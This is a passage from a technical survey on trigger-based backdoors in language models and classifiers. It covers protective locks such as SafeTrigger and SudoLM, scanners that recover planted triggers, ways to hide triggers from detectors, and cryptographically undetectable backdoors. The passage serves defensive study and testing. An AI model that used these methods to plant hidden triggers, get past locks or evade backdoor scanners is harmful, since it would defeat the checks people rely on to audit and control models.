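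They then acted as a hostile customer and added 11 harmful examples, each with a random phrase of their own in the system prompt. With this competing trigger, attack success rose from 5.5% to 18.76% (the tables give 18.86%). It reached 26.79% when the customer's original 100 harmful examples also carried the phrase. The random tokens that Wang and colleagues chose don't protect against this attack, because the attacker doesn't need to know the secret phrase.

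The result also depends on training settings unrelated to the trigger. With the same 11 examples but different learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of passes, attack success ranged from 12.83% to 33.21%, so one training run is a poor guide to how well the defence will work. SafeTrigger gave no protection against the prefill attack, which succeeded 94.55% of the time, but SafeTrigger was not designed to stop jailbreaks.

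The evidence on whether the defence harms the model's abilities is harder to interpret. SafeTrigger's score on school maths fell from 24.03% to 18.35%, and Li and Kim treat this as a side effect of the defence. But the model had also been through the customer's harmful fine-tuning, which could have caused the drop. They also ran the ability tests without the secret phrase, which the server adds to every request in real use.

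### Behaviour density and decision complexity

Li and Kim attribute the failures to two features of a trigger's design, behaviour density and decision complexity. Behaviour density is how much of the model's output the trigger controls. A fingerprint is "sparse" because it controls one fixed answer. SudoLM and SafeTrigger are "clustered" because they control whole classes of response, which overlap with what the model normally produces. Decision complexity is the number of judgements the model must make. A fingerprint requires none, SafeTrigger requires one (whether the phrase is present) and SudoLM requires two.

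On this account, clustered triggers that depend on several judgements should damage other abilities more, fade sooner with further training and be easier to bypass than sparse, simple ones. The fingerprint and SudoLM broadly fit. The fingerprinted model scored about the same as before on general tests, whereas the model with the author lock dropped from 76.30% to 64.14% on easy science questions. SafeTrigger fits less well. As a clustered trigger, it should have faded with further training, but the safety examples were added back during that training, so we can't tell whether it would have faded without them.

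The two SudoLM locks are a better test because they use the same method and require the same two judgements. The author lock did far worse than the medical one, although it covers a much narrower subject and should have done at least as well if density were the problem. The original paper's results show the same pattern. A more likely explanation is that medical questions look different from most others, while a question about a restricted author may differ from a permitted question only in the name.

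The account also describes outputs more fully than inputs. The fingerprint has a single output, but a wide range of inputs produces it, and an attacker explores that range. The evidence can't show which feature matters, because there are only three designs and both features rank them in the same order, apart from a tie on density. The two features are useful for deciding what to test first, but they can't replace the tests.

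### How many samples a test needs

If a model shows its fingerprint in a share $p$ of independent samples, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ samples is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At the 0.7% rate for empty prompts, the chance of seeing the fingerprint at least once in $n$ samples is $1-0.993^n$, or about 50% for 100 samples and 99% for 656. A tester who stopped at 100 would have had an even chance of seeing no activations and wrongly concluding that empty prompts don't trigger the fingerprint. An attacker could collect 656 samples from most models at almost no cost, but would still have to recognise the fingerprint among them.

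Rarer misactivations take many more samples to find:

| True rate | Samples for a 50% chance | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 99 | 427 | 656 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The 95% column also shows what a tester can conclude from finding no misactivations. If there are none in 2,995 samples, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. As a shortcut, zero misactivations in $n$ samples rules out rates above about $3/n$ at the same confidence. The shortcut fails for very small tests, but the exact formula still works. If none of the eight similar secrets had set off the fingerprint, the true rate could still have been as high as 31%. All eight did, so the rate for such secrets is probably at least 69%, a serious fault that even this small test could reveal.

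*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) applies this reasoning to ownership claims. Its fingerprint produced no false positives in calibration, but the paper still assumes a false-positive rate above zero because the calibration sample was finite. It calculates an upper limit on that rate for each of three base models and uses the highest to set a threshold. The owner can claim a suspect model only if at least 22 of 100 responses show the fingerprint. A designer could set a misactivation limit for any trigger in the same way.

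Sample size matters less when the rate is high. With 112 prompts, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish 50.9% from 47.3% but precise enough to reject the design. A sensible plan would therefore use thousands of samples for empty prompts and ordinary requests, where misactivation should be rare, and a few hundred for near-triggers and for each type of attack. The samples should also cover many different inputs, because 2,000 responses to one prompt measure only the rate for that prompt. The tester should repeat the plan after every model update, given Alpaca's effect on the medical lock.

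No practical test can directly measure a behaviour that occurs once in a billion requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes estimating how likely each test query is to produce the behaviour, then extrapolating from the highest estimates to the scale of real use. The method assumes that future queries will resemble past ones. That assumption may be reasonable for accidental misactivation, but an attacker will look for inputs that ordinary users never send.

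## Testing whether an outsider can recover the trigger

Trigger extraction means recovering a working trigger from a model without knowing it in advance. Researchers developed most extraction methods to catch malicious backdoors in models they had downloaded. The same methods can test whether a protective trigger is secret, because the weights don't show whether the person who planted a trigger meant well. If a method recovers a protective trigger, such as a hospital's access key, an outsider can use that method to get past the protection.

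For a designer who borrows these methods, a scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that a protective trigger is safe. People who scan downloaded models usually don't know what hidden behaviour to look for, but someone attacking a protective trigger probably does, because Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that the design is public. A scan that reveals only that the model has a trigger matters little, since the maker may have announced that already. The secret is lost once an outsider has any string that works, even if it isn't the original. Cryptographers have proved that no efficient test can find certain specially built backdoors, but the designs described so far use ordinary training and have no such guarantee.

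### Neural Cleanse and the smallest patch

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, a 2019 paper on image classifiers, treated a backdoor as a shortcut. To make a clean network call every picture a stop sign, someone would have to change a large part of each picture. In a backdoored network, a small sticker does it. The method takes each label $y_t$ in turn and looks for the smallest patch that sends all images to that label:

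$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_{x}\ell\big(y_t,f(x_{m,\Delta})\big)+\lambda\,|m|$$

Here $\Delta$ is a pattern of colours, and the mask $m$ sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel of a clean image $x$ to produce the patched image $x_{m,\Delta}$. The loss $\ell$ is large when the classifier $f$ gives the patched image some other label, $|m|$ is the size of the mask, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight mask size has in the total. Colours and mask values can change by tiny amounts, so the search can use the gradient to find the change that reduces the total fastest.

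A backdoored label should need a much smaller patch than the others. The method measures how far each label's patch size is from the median and divides that by the typical distance from the median. It flags a label if its patch is smaller than the median and the result is above 2. All six backdoored networks in the tests scored above 3, and their clean counterparts scored below 2. The method was less precise at identifying which label was backdoored. On a network that recognised 1,283 faces, it flagged the right label and 23 that had no backdoor.

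The recovered patches differed from the originals. On handwritten digits, the recovered patch had a size of 12 and the planted one 16, and on one face recognition network the sizes were 311 and 3,481. But the recovered patches all worked on more than 97.5% of images, slightly better than the planted ones. The networks had learned to respond to a wider range of patches than their trainers intended, so an outsider didn't need to recover the exact original.

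The search assumes that the trigger is a patch. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues) points out that methods like this fail when the trigger is a property of the whole image, such as its style.

### Why words are harder to search than pixels

*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang et al., 2025) describes three obstacles to doing the same with text. Tokens are discrete, so the search can't move towards a better trigger in small steps. There are also too many combinations, since a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens gives $30{,}000^k$ possible triggers of length $k$, which is 900 million for two tokens and 27 trillion for three. Finally, some words push a model towards an answer for good reasons. "Magnificent" makes a film review look positive to any competent model, so a search for words with that effect will produce false alarms.

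Their own method builds up a trigger one token at a time and keeps the 20 best candidates at each length. It penalises candidates that the model represents internally much like genuine examples of the target answer, which removes words like "magnificent". They tested it on ten copies of a small model, five of them poisoned, and could separate the poisoned copies from the clean ones. They list three-token results for two copies, and the planted phrase ranked first in one and second in the other. But these models only had to answer "positive" or "negative", and the search stopped at three tokens. A chatbot can write anything, so a tester has no short list of answers to work through.

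### The 2024 competition

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that gave outsiders a better starting position. The organisers trained five copies of Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests unless a secret string followed them. They poisoned a quarter of the training data to make the backdoors strong. Contestants received the weights, knew what the string did, and had a scoring model that rated how harmful an answer was. Someone who stole a model whose trigger design had been published would know about as much.

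Each team proposed one string per model, and the organisers added up the average ratings of the models' answers. Lower totals meant more harm. The total was 12.0 with no string and −37.7 with the planted strings. The winners scored −33.4 and the runner-up, Kryštof Mitka, scored −29.7, while half of the 12 teams scored closer to the total for no string. Mitka recovered one string exactly and another except for its last character. On one model, the winners found a string that worked better than the planted one and shared no tokens with it.

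Both leading entries compared the five models. A model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. All five models had started from the same weights, and the embeddings of tokens in a planted string had moved unusually far from their starting values. Focusing on these tokens reduced the winners' search from about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the models, and to 480 for the fifth. The organisers had also hinted that some strings were readable English, which helped Mitka guess missing words from the fragments.

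Rando and colleagues think a real investigator would rarely have several models that differ only in their triggers. Such sets may be more common when the triggers are protective. A publisher that gives each customer a copy with its own fingerprint creates one, and two customers could compare their copies. Even a single marked copy may have a public original to compare it with. Using random tokens in the trigger would stop an attacker from guessing the rest of a phrase, but it wouldn't hide which embeddings had changed.

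### Searching by behaviour can find jailbreaks instead

The winning string that shared no token with the planted one may not have used the backdoor at all. Hughes, Xing and colleagues studied this problem on a few hundred backdoored models, built from six base models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the searcher has the weights and knows what the backdoor does. Two methods that adjust a string step by step until the model stops refusing found many strings that worked, but these were generic jailbreaks and never the planted trigger. A third method measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights responsible for refusing, and recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

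Another test was a simple scan of the vocabulary, which added one token at a time to harmful requests. For most models, the planted token was among the most effective at jailbreaking the model, but so were many others, and in Qwen3-4B it ranked only in the middle. The training had made these models easier to jailbreak in general. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which seems to describe the same benchmark, concludes that some methods can flag a poisoned model but none reliably finds the backdoor.

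When a trigger guards restricted knowledge, it makes little practical difference whether an outsider finds the trigger or a jailbreak, since either releases the content. The distinction matters more for diagnosing the weakness. A designer can run the same search on a copy of the model trained without the trigger. If as many strings work on that copy, the weakness is in the model's refusals, and a longer trigger won't fix it.

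### Microsoft's scanner, step by step

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner from Microsoft that needs neither a set of related models nor a target answer. The scanner exploits the fact that all language models memorise some of their training data. The researchers found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more readily and accurately than clean examples.

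The scanner first collects text that the model leaks from its fine-tuning data. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue. With no message to answer, the model often reproduces some of that data. The scanner repeats this 510 times, varying the settings that control how the model picks each token. On models with a fixed planted response, between 54% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family.

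The next step borrows a technique that biologists use to find recurring patterns in DNA. The scanner groups similar outputs, keeps short sequences of characters found in at least a third of a group's outputs, and joins overlapping sequences into longer strings. It then cuts the strings from the largest group into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. Taking candidates from the leaked text keeps the list manageable, whereas searching every possible trigger would be infeasible.

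To rank the list, the scanner puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ from a set $\mathcal{P}$ and computes

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

A low score is suspicious. $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much attention the prompt's tokens give to the candidate. In a backdoored model, a trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attends to them little. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is the entropy of the output, meaning how uncertain the model is about each next token, plus penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat itself. The entropy falls when a trigger forces a fixed response. $L_{\text{div}}$ is the scaled log-probability of the model's normal answer when the candidate is present, so it falls when the candidate makes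 that answer unlikely. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set how much each signal counts.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. It adds each one to the start of 24 simple questions on unrelated subjects and measures how similar the answers are to each other, on a scale from 0 to 1. Normally the answers have little in common. If a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor.

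Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 41 models that had learned to give one fixed hostile response. The scanner detected 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Its top candidate was the exact trigger in 25 of the 41. It missed two models because the trigger wasn't among the recurring fragments, and three because it ranked pieces of the planted response above the trigger. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, by the same reasoning as for misactivations.

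A harder test used six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt mentioned a certain year, and the scanner detected five of them. For this test, the researchers changed the weights in the formula and replaced the similarity measure with a program that looks for security flaws. They say the scanner assumes no knowledge of the planted behaviour, but they had to know what kind of behaviour it was to choose that program.

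The same limitation affects protective triggers. Everyday questions would not expose a SudoLM key, because the model should answer them the same way with or without it. A tester would have to ask restricted questions to find the key, and harmful questions to find BackdoorAlign's secret phrase. The training data will also affect how much the model leaks. Half of the fine-tuning examples for the fixed-response models contained the trigger, whereas BackdoorAlign adds 11 examples containing its phrase to a customer's hundred or more. SudoLM's key is probably at greater risk, since the training data repeats the same ten tokens with every restricted question.

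### Why part of a trigger is often enough

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the fixed-response trigger's tokens, 100 of each size, and measured how often they set off the behaviour. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token did so about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B responded often to three or more of the five tokens, and Phi-4-mini responded less readily to partial triggers. There was no clear pattern by model size or training method. In two of the Llama models, the scanner's best candidate shared little more than its first character with the trigger but worked on every test question.

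The training objective probably explains this. The clean examples contain no part of the trigger and the triggered examples contain all of it, so the model can tell them apart by any distinctive piece. An unusual punctuation mark may work as well as the full string. Training never penalises the model for responding to a fragment.

The $10^{45}$ possible SudoLM keys matter only if the model checks all ten tokens. If one particular token were enough, an attacker could find it in at most 32,000 tries, one for each token in the vocabulary. Liu and colleagues used random wrong keys to test SudoLM, so they could not have detected this weakness. A designer should instead test pieces of the true key and report the success rate for each number of tokens.

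Completely different words may work too. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative trigger words also produced harmful answers from backdoored models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. However, those backdoors switched off refusals, and Hughes and colleagues' results suggest that some of the alternative words could be acting as ordinary jailbreaks rather than activating the backdoor.

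Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could make a trigger more exact by training the model not to respond to near-misses. A designer could do the same for a protective key by training the model on partial keys paired with refusals. This training may not be enough, since Li and Kim's fingerprint wrongly activated on similar secrets even though its training data included near-misses.

### Fingerprints and hosted models

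Microsoft warns in its announcement of the scanner that it may miss triggers planted as fingerprints. The announcement doesn't explain why, but the design suggests a reason. The scanner puts a fragment of at most ten tokens in front of another question, while an instructional fingerprint is a whole question with its own template, so the extra question could prevent the secret answer. This limitation may not protect a publisher, because a thief who knows the design could let the model continue from leaked fragments without adding a question, and would notice if the same odd answer kept appearing.

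The announcement also says that the scanner needs access to the model's files, because it has to read the attention patterns. Someone who can only send prompts has much less information. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, two entrants describe their attempt at a puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street, which had planted backdoors in three models with 671 billion parameters each. They first sent the models a wide range of prompts, which they list among the approaches that didn't quite work. One failed attempt is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the arithmetic for long triggers. Short or readable triggers are easier to find, and some models can apparently name their own triggers when asked.

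### When the trigger is a subject

A model can also learn to respond to a meaning, such as a topic or an attitude, that users can express in many ways, so there may be no recurring string to find. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) look for places where the suspect model's internal activity is hard to imitate, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*.

They start from a public model that they assume is clean, called the anchor. They train it to reproduce the suspect's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal processing and not the hidden part. For a new prompt $x$, the residual score adds up the remaining differences over all layers $l$:

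$$s(x)=\sum_{l}\big\lVert h_l^{\text{ref}}(x)-h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)\big\rVert_2$$

Here $h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)$ is the suspect's activation at layer $l$ after the last token of the prompt, and $h_l^{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the same activation in the trained anchor. A second version compares only the directions of the activations. A high score means that the suspect processes this prompt in a way that the anchor did not learn from ordinary prompts.

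The researchers scored and ranked 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects. One of their test models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. For that model, a group of ordinary questions about Harry Potter ranked first, even though the questions did not trigger the behaviour. Across eight backdoored models, the ranking scored between 0.40 and 0.85 on a measure that gives 1 to a perfect order, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order. However, the researchers had added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, so the ranking would be less helpful to an auditor whose prompts never touched on the trigger's subject.

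This method and Microsoft's seem to have opposite strengths. Haselhorst and colleagues had the Harry Potter model write 512 texts with no prompt, which resembles the first step of Microsoft's scanner. Only one of the texts was related to the backdoor. The residual score ranked it second, between two strings of numbers, so the score could pick out the useful leak once the model had produced it. The comparison is not entirely fair to Microsoft's method, because Haselhorst and colleagues did not run the full scanner and only about 5% of the Harry Potter model's training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's tests.

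When the trigger was an arbitrary string, the method revealed what the string unlocked but nothing about the string itself. Haselhorst and colleagues examined two of the models from the 2024 competition. The ranking score was among the highest for any backdoored model, but the top-ranked groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, weapons and threats. They don't expect the method to locate a memorised string that has no meaningful neighbours. On a model with an access key, it would probably show which subjects the key unlocks, which could itself be sensitive.

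A maker might try to hide the trigger from this method by training the suspect to stay close to the anchor. In the strongest version the researchers tried, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 86th place, but the trigger then worked only 13% of the time, which is too unreliable for a safety trigger. They tested this on only one backdoor, though, and other ways of hiding might weaken the trigger less.

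The method also depends on a suitable anchor. When the researchers used a Llama model to imitate a Qwen model, the ranking scores for two backdoors fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. A publisher that adds a trigger to a well-known open model gives an attacker an almost ideal anchor.

### Detecting a trigger and controlling it

Someone with the weights can also look for the parts of the network that respond to a trigger. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues did this in *LLM Forensics* (2026) using sparse autoencoders, small additional networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few active features from a large set. They studied English-French models that continued in French after one secret phrase and in German after another.

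For each feature, the researchers measured how well its activity separated prompts with the trigger phrase from translation requests and ordinary text. In the 8-billion-parameter model, many features did this almost perfectly. The researchers then tested whether the features controlled the behaviour by switching them off when the phrase was present and turning them up when it was absent.

One feature in an attention layer detected the French phrase perfectly, but turning up candidate features at that site produced French on only 1% of prompts, and switching them off had no effect. Features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, gave far more control. Switching off a selected set reduced the rate of French answers to the secret phrase from 82% to 3%, and turning up one feature produced French on 89% of prompts without the phrase. Switching off features also reduced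 the rate of German answers from 92% to zero, but no single feature at the same layer could produce German. Antoun and colleagues suggest this is because the model had seen little German in training.

A feature that activates on the trigger could therefore mislead a designer, because it may be good for detecting the trigger but the wrong feature to edit. These experiments also began with known triggers, so they don't show that an outsider could discover one. Even autoencoders trained without the trigger phrases found features that produced French on 91% of prompts and German on 93%, but the researchers used triggered prompts to choose which features to try.

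Working backwards from the behaviour to the trigger is harder. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried it with triggers based on meaning, such as the current year, and used autoencoder features to interpret what they found. They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

The steering results still matter to anyone who releases the weights of a locked model, because an attacker who can amplify the right feature doesn't need the key. But the model could already continue in French, and releasing restricted knowledge may take more than one feature, so the results don't establish that this attack works, and the risk still needs testing.

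### Trapdoors that attackers were meant to find

An older protective backdoor has also faced an expert attacker. In 2020 Shan and colleagues, some of whom had worked on Neural Cleanse, hid backdoors in image classifiers as traps. An attacker who wants to fool a classifier searches for a small change to an image that alters the classifier's answer, and the easiest change to find is one that activates the backdoor. Images that activate it produce a characteristic pattern of activity inside the classifier. The defender records that pattern and rejects any image that matches it.

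The security researcher Nicholas Carlini broke the basic version of the defence later that year. His images fooled the classifier without matching the pattern, which reduced the detection rate to zero. The break was only partial, because Shan and colleagues had changed the published version to resist his attack. Their first tests had used standard attacks that took no account of the trap. For a hidden safety trigger too, a test by someone who knows the design and is trying to defeat it is better evidence of security than many standard scans.

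Which tests are relevant depends on what an attacker is likely to have.

| Access | Method | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers only | Guessing, as in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* | Short or readable triggers, with luck | Long random strings |
| An image classifier's weights and some clean images | *Neural Cleanse* | A small patch that works like the trigger | Triggers such as image style |
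| Weights of several models with the same origin | Comparing embeddings, as in Rando and colleagues' competition | The trigger's tokens, sometimes in the right order | Probably triggers with no fixed wording |
| Weights, and knowledge of the behaviour | Adjusting or scanning strings, as Hughes and colleagues did | Many jailbreaks, and the planted trigger 42% of the time with the best method | Most planted triggers |
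| Weights, and a way to recognise the behaviour | Leaked text and ranked candidates, from Bullwinkel and colleagues | Fixed strings, whole or in part | Some fingerprints, and probably triggers based on meaning |
| Weights, and a clean related model | Activation matching, from Haselhorst and colleagues | The subject of a trigger, or of what it unlocks | The exact wording of an arbitrary string |
| Weights, and the trigger itself | Sparse autoencoders, as used by Antoun and colleagues | Features that detect the trigger or control the behaviour | A trigger the tester doesn't already know |

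## What cryptography can guarantee about hiding a trigger

A trigger that no current scanner can find may still be found by a better one later. A cryptographic proof aims to rule out future methods too, by showing that any efficient way to find the trigger could also be used to solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is infeasible to solve. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first such proofs for backdoors.

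"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key, which lets it make a small change to any application so that the classifier approves it. The backdoor is "undetectable" if no efficient program can tell this classifier from an honestly trained one. The definition has a black-box version and a white-box version, in which the program has both the weights and the training data. A separate property, non-replicability, means that seeing examples of the trigger doesn't help anyone make new ones. The company is an attacker here, but the designer of a safety trigger might want the same properties.

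### A signature as the trigger

The first construction replaces the secret phrase with a digital signature. The owner signs a message with a secret signing key, and anyone can use the public verification key to check that the signature matches the message. Someone without the signing key cannot feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing valid signatures on many others.

The maker builds the verification key, and the calculation that uses it, into the model alongside the original network $h$. The new model $\tilde h$ reads every input as three parts: $w$, which is most of the input, a single bit $y$, and a string $\sigma$ as long as a signature. There are two possible decisions, written as $+1$ and $-1$:

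$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y)\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

To activate the trigger, the key holder sets $y$ to the decision they want, signs $w$ and $y$ together, and writes the signature into $\sigma$. If the signature is valid, the model outputs the chosen decision. Otherwise, the original network answers. In a safety trigger, the chosen decision could be a refusal.

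The two models differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so a tester who found a difference by sending queries would have forged a signature. Secure signatures can be built from any one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, so the proof assumes only that such functions exist. The guarantee also covers part of the white-box case, because the weights contain only the public key and someone who reads them still can't make a trigger. In this respect the design follows Kerckhoffs's principle better than a memorised phrase does.

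Inspecting the weights may still reveal that a trigger exists. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check, and Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues say in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) that it would be easy to find by inspection.

A simpler version of the construction shows why the signature is necessary. It divides the input into $n$ groups of numbers, and a secret bit for each group sets whether its count of non-negative numbers must be odd or even. The trigger activates only if every group matches its bit. An arbitrary input passes with probability $2^{-n}$, so accidental activation is extremely rare. But anyone who reads the weights, or sees enough triggered inputs, can work out the secret bits and trigger the model.

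If the trigger is a memorised phrase, one leaked log entry reveals it, and anyone can then add it to any other request. A signature is valid only for the message it signs, so copying it into a different request does not activate the trigger. However, someone who resends a whole triggered input unchanged will activate the trigger again, which matters for a stop command.

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, implemented the signature design for image classifiers. They used it for an attack and for three kinds of protection: proving ownership, authenticating users and tracing leaks. Their verifier is a separate block beside the network, so fine-tuning the network does not degrade it. Their guarantees assume an adversary with only black-box access. Someone who stole the model files could presumably delete the verifier and keep the network.

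### A trigger hidden from someone with the weights

The second construction achieves white-box undetectability, but only for models with a single hidden layer. In the main example, each unit in that layer multiplies the input $x$ by a list of random weights $g_i$, adds a random shift $b_i$ and takes a cosine. Training chooses only the weights $w_i$ that combine the units:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

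The maker picks a secret vector $k$ and generates the random weights so that each product $\langle g_i,k\rangle$ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an input then moves every cosine by an odd number of half-turns, which reverses its sign:

$$\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x+k\rangle+b_i)\big)\approx-\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)$$

When every term in the sum changes sign, so does the classifier's decision. The maker generates the weights specially but does the rest of the training normally. To detect the backdoor, a tester would have to distinguish those weights from ordinary random numbers.

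The proof assumes that certain lattice problems are infeasible to solve, even for quantum computers. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the problems involve finding unusually short steps between its points. Cryptographers already rely on this assumption for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A second version, for networks with a different kind of unit, assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern in a few coordinates of otherwise random data.

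This trigger would make a poor access key. Every triggered input is an ordinary input plus the same vector $k$, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other and recover the key. Even if the key stays secret, the hidden backdoor gives its owner no exclusive power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that manipulate the model even more strongly than the key does.

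### What counts as an honest model

A proof of white-box undetectability compares the backdoored model with an honest model. In the 2022 construction, the honest model's first layer consists of random numbers from a known distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* points out that an already trained model has no such baseline, because nobody can write down the distribution of its weights. Much of the later work therefore depends on how it defines the honest model.

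In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues assume that every maker, honest or not, obfuscates its models before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. They use a strong form, indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs behave the same, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart. Under this assumption, any network can carry a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. They extend the method to language models by hiding the signal in ordinary-looking text. They call their constructions purely theoretical, and indistinguishability obfuscation is still far too inefficient for practical use.

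Bogdanov and colleagues hide a trigger without obfuscation, but only in networks whose first layer is a fixed set of random weights that compresses the input, and whose later layers neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences. Compression maps some pairs of different inputs to almost the same point, but finding such a pair is infeasible under standard lattice assumptions. The maker first chooses a secret vector $z$, then generates the layer so that adding $z$ to any input barely changes the output. The resulting weights have almost the same distribution as weights generated without a trigger, so no test can tell them apart much better than guessing, however much computing power it uses.

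This trigger makes two inputs look alike to the model, so it is better suited to proving ownership than to setting off a refusal. The maker reveals $z$, and anyone can check with two queries that the model gives nearly the same output for $z$ as for an all-zero input. A thief can't produce such a vector for the released model. Revealing $z$ means the proof works only once, but Bogdanov and colleagues expect that zero-knowledge proofs, which show that someone knows a secret without revealing it, could make it reusable. The theorem applies only to the model as released, so it doesn't guarantee that the check will still work after a thief alters the weights.

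The table compares these designs with a memorised phrase, taking the assumptions behind each proof as true.

| Design | Can the weights reveal that it exists? | Does seeing it used let an outsider make new triggers? | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised phrase | Sometimes | Yes | Any fine-tuned model |
| Signature | Probably | No | Any model |
| Random features | No | Yes | One hidden layer with random weights |
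| Random first layer | No | Yes | Some deep networks |
| Obfuscated network | No, if honest models are obfuscated too | No | Any network, in theory |

Two papers from May 2026 try to bring white-box undetectability to ordinary image classifiers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) works with already trained classifiers. Eggen and colleagues object that its clean baseline is a copy of the original model with random noise added to the weights, which no normal training would produce. Their method strengthens a direction that the network already uses to separate two classes. The backdoor survived five standard defences, including Neural Cleanse, unless the defence also ruined the model. But they only conjecture that it is undetectable, so these results are the same kind of evidence as a scan that fails to find a backdoor.

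### Cryptographic circuits in a transformer

Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic backdoors into transformers, the type of network behind current language models. According to Eggen and colleagues, Draguns's team translated a program for the cryptographic check directly into weights rather than training the model to perform it. No efficient attacker can find an input that activates the backdoor, even with access to the weights. But the construction isn't fully white-box undetectable, so someone inspecting the weights might still notice that something is there.

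This kind of secrecy is close to what an access key needs. The maker can announce that the model has a lock, as long as nobody can work out the key. However, the guarantee covers only attacks that search for a working input. An attacker might release the locked content without the key by fine-tuning the model, as can be done with simpler locks, or by finding the check and removing it.

### A game between attacker and defender

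The constructions so far concern finding a trigger or noticing that one exists. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) instead studies whether someone given a particular input can tell that it is a trigger. With a malicious backdoor, that person is a defender monitoring the model, while with a protective one, it could be an outsider who has the weights and has intercepted some requests.

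One formal model of backdoor detection is a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from some class of yes-or-no functions. The trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random from that distribution. Next, the attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class, which must give a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$ but may differ from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. Finally, the defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must say which pair it received. A class is defendable if some defender strategy wins this game with high probability, whatever the attacker does. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor.

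With unlimited computing power, the result depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of answers. The defender's best chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. For a class with VC dimension 1,000, the defender wins reliably only if the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in 1,000. It may seem odd that rarer backdoors are easier to catch. The defender's strategy is to learn a fresh function from small random samples of the suspect's answers, repeat this many times, and take a majority vote on the suspicious input. If the backdoor is rare, the samples probably miss it, so the vote gives the original answer and exposes the difference.

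That strategy can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class from examples, an efficient defence exists too. Defence can also be easier than learning, as it is for decision trees. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a backdoor that affects very few inputs has to come at the end of a long series. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender can flag any input that takes unusually many questions.

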